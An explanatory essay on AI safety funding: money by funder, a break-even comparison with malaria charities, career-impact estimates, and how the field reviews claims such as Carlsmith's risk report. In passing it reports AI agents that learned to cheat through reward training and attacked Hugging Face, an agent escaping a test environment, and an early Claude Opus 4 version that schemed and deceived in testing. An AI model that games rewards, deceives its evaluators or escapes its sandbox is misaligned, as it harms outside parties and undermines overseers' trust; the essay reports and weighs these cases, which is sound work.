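Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the figure rose to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Transformer's count of $205 million since January 2024 is much lower, perhaps because Coefficient's public list of grants omits some of the largest.

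Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people who seek or make grants, has rough figures for thirteen funders.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate; the programme also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people |
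| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly other donors' money; the 2026 figure is a target |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure is a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target for money pooled from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly AI, with some grants to other causes |
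| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Some of this is the larger funders' money, passed on |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Both totals count some money twice, but they leave out what companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. In June the foundation said it was finalizing grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. It gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024 for all purposes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but its stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion by March 2026.

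Critics' totals for spending on AI risk are out of date. Fortune (2025) cites the scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion over the years for work on existential risk from AI. Coefficient alone now expects to spend that much in one year.

The field is still tiny next to the industry it studies. El Louadi's projection of $250 billion for AI research and development in 2025 comes to about $440 for every dollar these funders gave. That ratio doesn't show that another dollar would do any good.

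Work on other catastrophes gets less money than work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

GiveWell directed roughly $427 million in 2025, based on its report that $303 million, or 71% of the money, went to programmes other than its top charities (GiveWell, 2026). Governments and foundations together give tens of billions of dollars a year for health in poor countries, so GiveWell directs a small but unusually well-studied part of that funding.

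The headcount figures are older than the funding figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research. A commenter thought the estimate left out dozens of organizations.

It is hard to tell how much of this money would otherwise have bought mosquito nets. Coefficient's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When Forbes India's *Change agents* profiled the couple, the largest share of their giving had gone to global health, and Coefficient says it is increasing its giving there too. In October 2026 it announced that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. These facts are evidence against the claim that AI safety has taken money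 from malaria, at least at this funder, though the couple could still have given the AI money to fight malaria as well.

### The break-even calculation

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash payments to Nigerian parents who vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. These averages cover money GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024. At $4,500, the middle of the range, $1 billion saves about 222,000 people.

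For the same sum to save as many people by preventing extinction, it has to lower the risk by

budget ÷ (cost of saving a life × lives at stake).

If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, that is

$1 billion ÷ ($4,500 × 8.2 billion) ≈ 0.000027,

or 0.0027 percentage points. In other words, the billion dollars must have about one chance in 37,000 of preventing extinction. The table varies one assumption at a time. In the rows about harm, the work either lowers the risk by the stated amount or raises it by the same amount.

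| Change from the basic case | Cut in risk needed from $1 billion | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0027 percentage points | 1 in 37,000 |
| A life costs $3,500 | 0.0035 | 1 in 29,000 |
| A life costs $5,500 | 0.0022 | 1 in 45,000 |
| A life costs $10,000 | 0.0012 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 50 billion lives are at stake | 0.00044 | 1 in 225,000 |
| 100 trillion lives are at stake | 0.00000022 | 1 in 450 million |
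| 10% chance that the work does harm | 0.0034 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 25% chance | 0.0054 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 40% chance | 0.014 | 1 in 7,400 |

The comparison changes little across GiveWell's current range of costs per life saved. But another billion dollars, more than twice what GiveWell directed in 2025, might push the cost above that range. The cheapest programmes would run out of children to reach, and $10,000 a life might then be more realistic.

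The result depends most on how many future people are counted. The 50 billion lives correspond to Thorstad's pessimistic case, in which the risk stays at 20% a century and each century has ten billion people. The 100 trillion is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate if humanity stays on Earth. Someone who counts that many lives needs very little evidence that the work helps, but does need to be confident that it helps more than it harms. If the work has a 50% chance of helping and a 50% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake.

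The calculation also counts every life equally. GiveWell's programmes mostly save small children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive has perhaps 45 years left. Counting years instead of lives raises the required cut by about a third.

A programme can easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives than the same money would elsewhere. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their $400 billion plan saves about 4.6 million people worldwide in expectation, at roughly $88,000 each. That is very cheap for an American agency that pays $7 million to prevent a death, but it is about 20 times the cost of saving a life through malaria prevention. Jones's baseline is far less favourable still, because a billion dollars achieves only about a three-hundredth of the risk reduction needed to break even.

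A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objected that Jones values a life at $10 million, while GiveWell's charities can save one for about $5,000. The objection is sound for a donor who is free to give anywhere, but weaker for the American government, which has been cutting foreign aid and would be unlikely to spend the money on malaria if it didn't spend it on AI.

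### Estimates of what a career or a grant achieves

Nobody can measure a cut in risk of 0.0027 percentage points. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, calls randomized trials impossible because they would need many worlds, some with the research and some without. It rates Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed to a result, as "even more impossible". It recommends estimating intermediate results and checking whether the answer is plausible. It doesn't really recommend using other funders' standards as a benchmark, and that seems right, since those funders may have no better evidence.

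The best-known direct estimates use a unit called the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* presents several models. The simplest supposes that an increase from 350 safety workers to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, and that each new person contributes equally:

0.10 ÷ 9,650 ≈ 0.00001,

or about ten microdooms for each career. A model with diminishing returns gives 49 for the next person to join. A further model supposes that a few people achieve much more than the rest. In that one, a safety worker in the middle of the field averts 31 microdooms, and one who does better than 90% of colleagues averts 269.

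These results are far above break-even. If a career costs $10 million (40 years at $250,000 a year), a billion dollars pays for a hundred careers, and each has to avert only about 0.27 microdooms to break even. Even if the lowest estimate from the post's models were 30 times too high, the work would still compare well with malaria prevention.

But the ten percentage points are an assumption, and the models otherwise do little more than divide the benefit among people. The post calls them "extremely naive and simple" and assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20%. The simplest model is more useful for finding the break-even point, which the extra 9,650 people would reach if their careers together lowered the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who starts from a 20% risk may find that easy to believe, but a sceptic who puts the whole risk at 0.1% has to reject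 it, because the reduction would be larger than the risk itself.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) combines guesses about the size of the risk, how much research can reduce it, and whether someone else would have done the work anyway. On what its author considers very conservative inputs, a new researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars given to GiveWell's charities. At $4,500 a life, $3 million would save about 670 people. The author endorses the figure only as an illustration of what follows from a sceptic's own assumptions. That is a fair use of it, but a sceptic who thinks research achieves nothing would get an estimate of zero.

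Each of these models uses an opinion about what the whole field can achieve as an input, so none of them is independent evidence for that opinion.

### Evidence of results

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that companies adopted. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, had people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task. They trained a second model to predict which attempt people would prefer, then trained the AI to do what that model predicted people would like. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The leading developers all adopted the method or close variants.

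That achievement is why chatbots mostly follow instructions and refuse many dangerous requests, but it is poor evidence about the danger that worries researchers most. An AI that learns to please its judges may also learn to hide what they would dislike, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to cheat through reward-based training. Marcus's complaint that nobody has demonstrated a solution to the core problem still stands.

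Outside testing has also influenced what companies release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a safety organization, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version after further training. Apollo's warning may have helped, but Anthropic was running its own tests and might have corrected the faults without it.

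Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also received this funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million, and Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. OpenAI needed outsiders who could work through the agents' records, and few organizations had the skills. Without the earlier grants, the public might know much less about what happened. This knowledge is the kind of intermediate result that the SoGive review recommends counting, but it lowers the risk only if companies or governments act on it.

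Alexander writes in *Open Thread 451* that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, who lead the main AI companies, agreed in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". In Congress, two representatives have presented a draft of nearly 300 pages that would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law. Leicht explains in *The Flood* that the draft would also strengthen the government's centre for testing AI and, in exchange, override many other state laws on AI.

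It is hard to say how much credit donors to AI safety deserve for this. They paid for years of the research and advocacy that politicians now draw on, but the summer's hacking incidents might have produced much the same promises without that work. The pledge and the draft bill also haven't produced results yet. But the break-even cut in risk is so small that the donors would need only a little of the credit. If a federal law lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and the donors' money had made its passage 3% more likely, that alone would justify spending more than a billion dollars.

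### Work that may have increased the danger

The method that trained chatbots to follow instructions also made them commercially useful. ChatGPT used it, and the product's success in late 2022 brought a rush of investment into AI. Critics inside the field argue that safety researchers, by working on the method, sped up the technology they feared. The researchers' defenders reply that companies wanted useful products and would soon have found the method themselves, and that researchers needed models that follow instructions before they could study harder problems.

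The reply is plausible, but even a small acceleration can lose the field a lot of work. Suppose that a $10 million project brings a dangerous system forward by one month. The field then loses about $150 million of work, at 2026 levels of spending, and probably would have had better models to study in that month. The project has to be very useful to make up for that. If it brings the system forward by only a day, the loss falls to about $5 million of work.

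Donors also funded some of the AI companies' early growth. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India notes that both companies stressed safety above all at the time. Both are now leaders in the race to build more powerful systems. Tuna and Moskovitz provided far less than later investors, but they did so when the companies had few other backers. Their money may also have done good, if these companies take more care than whoever would have led in their place. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so donors have to rely mostly on judgement to decide whether the grant to OpenAI helped.

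A commenter under *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thinks that work on AI is rarely neutral, because even worthless research does harm by distracting people, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. This is too pessimistic about ordinary failed research, most of which nobody reads. The worry is serious when the research is prominent, though, because a company might release a system relying on a safety method that doesn't work.

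Political spending can also backfire. Many employees of AI companies are becoming rich as their companies go public, and Leicht expects some of them to spend heavily on AI policy. He argues that the money will arouse suspicion and provoke opponents if it goes too visibly to the few groups that can already take it. Heavy spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI at all.

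Some funders now routinely consider possible harm when deciding on grants. In 2026 the organizers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of outside organizations for nonbinding advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed, according to Manifund. The number of disputed grants suggests that a 10 or 25% chance of harm is reasonable to use in the break-even calculation for some kinds of work, though it is probably too high for others, such as finding security holes and reporting them privately.

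### What the next billion adds

Most estimates average the field's total effect over all its people or dollars, but a donor adds to work that others have already funded. A commenter under *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. The first researchers take the most promising ideas, so the average exaggerates what the next one achieves.

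Suppose each doubling of the field's annual budget lowers the risk by the same amount. When the budget is $1.85 billion, another billion is about 0.62 of a doubling, so that billion is better spent on AI risk than on malaria prevention if a doubling lowers the risk by more than 0.0044 percentage points. At $20 billion a year, another billion is only 0.07 of a doubling, so a doubling would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.038 points. Even if the danger stays the same, the work could therefore be an excellent use of money today and a poor one after a tenfold expansion.

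AI wealth could fund such an expansion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public as planned. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that much of the field's funding depends on the companies, and asks how likely they are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft thought this might not matter much, because money for safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

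People are already scarcer than money at the top of the field. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, and it agreed to a $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. Such speed is valuable if time is short, but it also makes it more likely that some of the money will go to weak projects.

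Some good small projects still seem to lack funding. One new fund that Manifund describes received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million covered only 33. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post by Coefficient, claims that outside donors can often do two to five times as much good per dollar as the next grant from Coefficient's main funder, partly by backing groups which that funder is not well placed to support. Coefficient is looking for partners, so it has an incentive to make this claim. Alexander argues more narrowly that billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered" and that small donors matter most to political candidates and partisan groups that can't accept some institutional money.

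Diminishing returns are still a problem if the risk is higher, and may be a worse one. If alignment turns out to be easy, companies will probably solve it without more grants, and if it is close to impossible, more grants won't solve it either. Extra research matters mainly when the problem is hard enough that people might fail but not so hard that they are bound to. Someone who puts the risk at 90% because they think alignment is nearly hopeless may expect another researcher to achieve less than someone who puts it at 20% would, and has more reason to spend the money on slowing AI down.

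### Work that also prevents ordinary harm

Some projects are worthwhile even if AI could never kill everyone. *Open Thread 428* reports that Coefficient's biosecurity team has asked for proposals on protective equipment and clean air. Better ventilation would slow an engineered plague and also reduce flu every winter. Suppose that $1 billion spent on ventilation prevented 100,000 deaths from ordinary infections. The spending would then need to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.0015 percentage points, instead of 0.0027, to match malaria prevention.

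Computer security offers similar benefits. Better protection makes a company's models harder to steal, and better test environments make it harder for an agent to escape and attack someone else's website. But companies already have a commercial reason to prevent theft and embarrassment, so a donor who pays for this work may only be saving them the expense. Donors add more by funding work that mostly benefits people outside these companies, such as checking widely used free software for security holes.

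The priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's work, include labelling requirements and liability laws, which could help people who are cheated or injured in ordinary ways through the use of AI. He also supports speed limits on AI development. Slower development might prevent some ordinary accidents, but it would also delay medicines and other benefits, so the case for a strict limit depends much more on a real threat of catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks that threat is negligible can support liability laws and still reject a speed limit, while a donor who puts the risk at 10% may well decide that promoting a speed limit is the better use of a billion dollars.

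## How these researchers check one another's work

A donor who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has usually taken that figure, or the arguments behind it, from people who work on AI safety. Most donors can't test the arguments themselves, so they rely on these people to find one another's mistakes.

### Forums, conferences and a planned journal

Much of the field's work first appears as a post on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers argue about it in the comments and vote on it, which affects how many other people see it. Every December, LessWrong's users also review posts from the previous calendar year and vote on which have held up. The people who built the Alignment Forum chose a website over a journal because they expected faster and more thorough criticism. But according to Transformer, writers need the "significant trust" of existing members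 to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough.

Open comment does find serious mistakes. When Bates estimated the risk at about 1.6%, a reader objected that this was a geometric mean, which multiplies the possible figures together and takes a root. This gives a much lower answer than an ordinary average when the figures are far apart. The reader thought the estimate should be 9.65%, six times as high. The essay was competing for a prize that FTX's charitable fund had offered for changing its mind about AI, and the higher figure would have put it roughly outside the winning range. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review* (2026) made a smaller mistake, wrongly saying that an academic publisher ran a paid review service. A commenter noticed, and the writer corrected the post.

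Nobody has to comment on work posted online, though, and *An Alignment Journal* says such work rarely gets a deep expert review unless it is very popular. Even popular work can wait a long time. For example, in an October 2025 post, Toby Ord inferred from redacted charts that a common way of training AI was near its effective limit. The Effective Altruism Forum gave the post more prominence in February 2026. In April, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, was still considering whether to evaluate it (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

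Technical researchers also use ordinary peer review. The 2017 and 2022 papers that developed training from human feedback both appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The planned alignment journal would pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with bonuses for speed and quality. For each accepted paper, one reviewer will write a public abstract describing its strengths and weaknesses. The founders tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, where reviews cost about $850 per paper. *The Alignment Journal* gives a board of eight senior editors authority over all scholarly decisions. The journal will initially favour foundational research, such as the theory of agents and formal proofs of safety, so estimates of the probability of catastrophe may fall outside its scope.

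### Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% received far more scrutiny than most. In 2021, while working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he announced his work in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which linked to a public copy and invited comments. He described the views as rough, unstable and his own.

His employer then asked other people for reviews. According to Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would see the answers by default so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could also send private remarks to the funder. Twelve reviewers agreed to publication, two of them anonymously, and Carlsmith published replies to some of their comments. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public. In 2023 the funder paid the forecasting company Good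 Judgment to collect 21 more reviews from superforecasters.

The table gives their probabilities for three of Carlsmith's six claims and for an existential catastrophe by 2070. The probability for each claim is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| Reviewer | Powerful AI is possible by 2070 | Making it safe is much harder than making it look safe | Serious failures disempower all humanity | Existential catastrophe |
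|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | Not given separately | More than 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
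| *Superforecasters (median)* | 80% | 58% | 5% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | More than 99% | Not given | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Reviewers' estimates of the chance that powerful AI is possible by 2070 differed by a factor of about ten, but their estimates of the chance that it would be hard to make safe differed by a factor of nearly a thousand. Wallace, for example, suspected that people could hardly learn to build such systems without coming to understand their goals. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct most failures fairly easily, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time.

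Some reviewers also criticized the method. Kokotajlo and Soares worried that a long chain of claims makes people underestimate the overall probability. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to about 44%, yet he gave 65% overall. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed about 2%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the report clear and well-reasoned but its figure much too low. Good Judgment's later survey included a question about the problem with long chains, so the early reviews may have improved that survey. The superforecasters' medians for the six claims multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the whole argument.

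The reviews did not produce agreement. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% about a year after the draft. When the superforecasters later gave a median of 1%, he moved only somewhat towards them. He said their arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. A journal editor could have required him to answer the main objections in the report itself, where later readers would see them, though a journal wouldn't have forced him to adopt someone else's probability either.

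Many people have learned of the argument through other people's versions of it. One such version, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, is a summary that began as a student's course project. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines the evidence for the steps of a similar argument.

### The case against the community's checking

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, thinks reviews of this kind are a poor substitute for journal peer review. Journals send manuscripts to anonymous specialist reviewers, and editors reject papers or demand changes on the reviewers' advice. Open Philanthropy usually told writers who their reviewers were, and Thorstad had never heard of it dropping a report after bad reviews. He argues that reviewers who want to stay on good terms with the funder will soften their criticism, especially if the funder publishes it for an audience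 of effective altruists.

His own review suggests that people can resist this pressure, since he told the funder that its researcher's estimate was 250,000 times too high. But readers can't see what the other reviewers left out, and they don't know why the economist kept his or her review private.

The source of the money makes this worry more serious. One organization employed Carlsmith, commissioned the reviews and paid for the superforecasters' study, and its grants are worth more if the risk is high. It has also funded much of the rest of the field, including training programmes for new researchers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, complained in 2021 that the field relied on one contested set of beliefs about technology and the future, held by a small and unrepresentative group. Cremer said colleagues had warned the pair that they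 could lose funding if they criticized leading effective altruists. Such a fear can keep people quiet even if the funder would never punish criticism.

People also tend to join the field because its arguments have persuaded them. Many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings led them to it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the community as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers suggests that safety researchers have few links with the researchers who study AI ethics and present harms, who might be the most willing to object.

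Adding reviewers helps much less if they share assumptions. Suppose a report has a serious flaw and each of 12 reviewers independently has a 50% chance of noticing it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.5¹², or about one in 4,000. But if there is a 30% chance that the flaw lies in something they all take for granted, they will all miss it at least 30% of the time. A thirteenth reviewer with the same background would make almost no difference.

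Wishful or fearful thinking can affect experiments as well as forecasts. One group of researchers has compared work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to attempts half a century ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers often saw language in gestures that had simpler explanations. The critics argue that someone who expects AI to go rogue may likewise think a model is scheming when it is only following a confusing instruction. They want stricter tests because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

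*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as parts of one system. The same community can attract a student, teach the student which questions matter, publish the answers and award the prizes. Its claims reach the public through members who work in companies, universities and policy organizations, and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the community for solutions. Thorstad says most academics don't read the work because nobody has reviewed it properly. If he is right, governments may hear a claim before many independent specialists have examined it. The paper explains how that can happen, but doesn't establish whether the claims are wrong.

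### How much better journals are

Thorstad cites some evidence for journal peer review. American medical research proposals that got better scores from reviewers later produced more papers and citations. Manuscripts that referees at four leading economics journals rated more favorably also received more citations. In one survey, 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary. But citations measure a paper's influence better than its truth, and researchers who have built their careers on peer review are not neutral judges of it.

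Peer review is also weaker in computer science than in many other fields. The work is hard and unpaid, and one of the main conferences published a warning because so many reviewers were handing it to ChatGPT. In 2021 NeurIPS gave the same 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on nearly a quarter of them. A safety paper accepted at such a conference has had some outside scrutiny, but acceptance is far from proof that the result is sound.

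Forum users argue that they can't wait for journals. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the leading edge of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". That is a good reason to publish quickly, but not to skip review, since a paper can go online at once and to a journal later. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, their reasons included not knowing how to write papers for them and being too busy. They also said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is close to what the critics allege.

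The reviews of Carlsmith's work partly answer the charge that reviewers all think alike. Five of the twelve reviewers gave a higher estimate than he did and seven gave a lower one. Readers can compare their reasons, whereas a journal's readers normally see only the published paper. A journal referee could have checked whether Carlsmith knew the relevant research and whether his conclusions followed from his premises, but not whether his 5% estimate was right.

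Open criticism can be harsh too. In 2023 anonymous critics wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that research by Conjecture, an AI safety company, fell below the standard of a workshop paper. Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and refused to answer it in detail. Forum readers could not make the company answer, whereas a journal editor could have held back its papers until it did.

### A proposed code

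*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter rules for the field's papers. Ordinary AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and usually report its average performance. Safety researchers often need evidence that a system will not do something even rarely, and that evidence must hold even if the system behaves well only during testing. A 99.9% success rate, which is excellent for most purposes, may not be enough for them because the remaining 0.1% could include a disaster.

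Under the code, researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, release their code and data, keep a list of what they don't know, and let outsiders look for flaws in their results. The requirements would rise with the stakes, so someone exploring an idea would only have to label guesses as guesses, note the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone whose claim supports the release of a system or a government decision would have to follow all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee with at least one independent member would have to sign a public record of what kind of material they had withheld and when the committee would reconsider.

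Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also rather unfair, because a replication cannot begin until a paper appears, so a new paper can hardly cite one. Navaie was the only person who judged the papers and did not compare them with ordinary AI papers, which are also seldom replicated. A study of at least 30 papers is in progress, with a second person checking the judgements.

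A referee might also have improved the proposal, because two of its tables give different eighth principles. In one it is "epistemic hygiene", meaning that researchers should look for bias, and in the other it is "decision relevance", meaning that they should explain what officials may conclude from their results.

These checks work better for experiments than for forecasts. Another team with access to a model can repeat a test of whether it cheats, but they can't repeat Carlsmith's judgement that power-seeking AI has a 40% chance of disempowering humanity once it has done serious harm. The nearest equivalent is to ask people with different assumptions to make their own estimates without seeing his, but the reviewers had all read his report before making theirs.

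### What weak checking implies

If few outsiders have tested a claim, it is more likely to contain an undiscovered mistake, and a careful reader should consider a wider range of possible answers. The claim may still be true, and the best estimate need not fall. A donor who started with Carlsmith's 5% and then gave all twelve reviewers' estimates equal weight would arrive at about 17%, or about 6% without the two highest. Both averages are above 5%, so the donor would be no less worried, though much less sure of the answer.

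Mistakes can also make the danger look too small. A former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, and that the company's lawyers and communications staff searched papers for embarrassing implications. Readers may therefore see too many alarming papers from non-profits and too few from companies.

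Sceptics' arguments often get no more review than the arguments they attack. Pinker made his case in open letters and emails. Thorstad says he spends about four hours on a typical blog post, which nobody vets, compared with four months on a paper, and he advises readers to prefer the papers. His criticism of peer review in the field is itself a blog post, so readers have to judge it by its arguments.

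A person can also distrust the community's checking and still believe that the danger is large. *Against EA community received wisdom* urges effective altruists to put little or no trust in their movement's leaders and forums. It was written by a safety researcher who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

Weak checking matters most when a decision depends on one uncertain number. If researchers report a security hole in a company's test environment, the company's engineers need little trust in the report because they can look for the hole themselves. A government that wants to halt AI development because of a 10% risk can't check the 10% the same way, so if there is time, it should ask people outside the field to examine the argument before it acts.

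Better review would cost little by the field's standards. The new journal's founders think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. At that price, reviewing 1,000 papers a year would cost $3 million, or 0.3% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. The harder task would be finding enough qualified reviewers from outside the community and persuading them that the work is worth reading.
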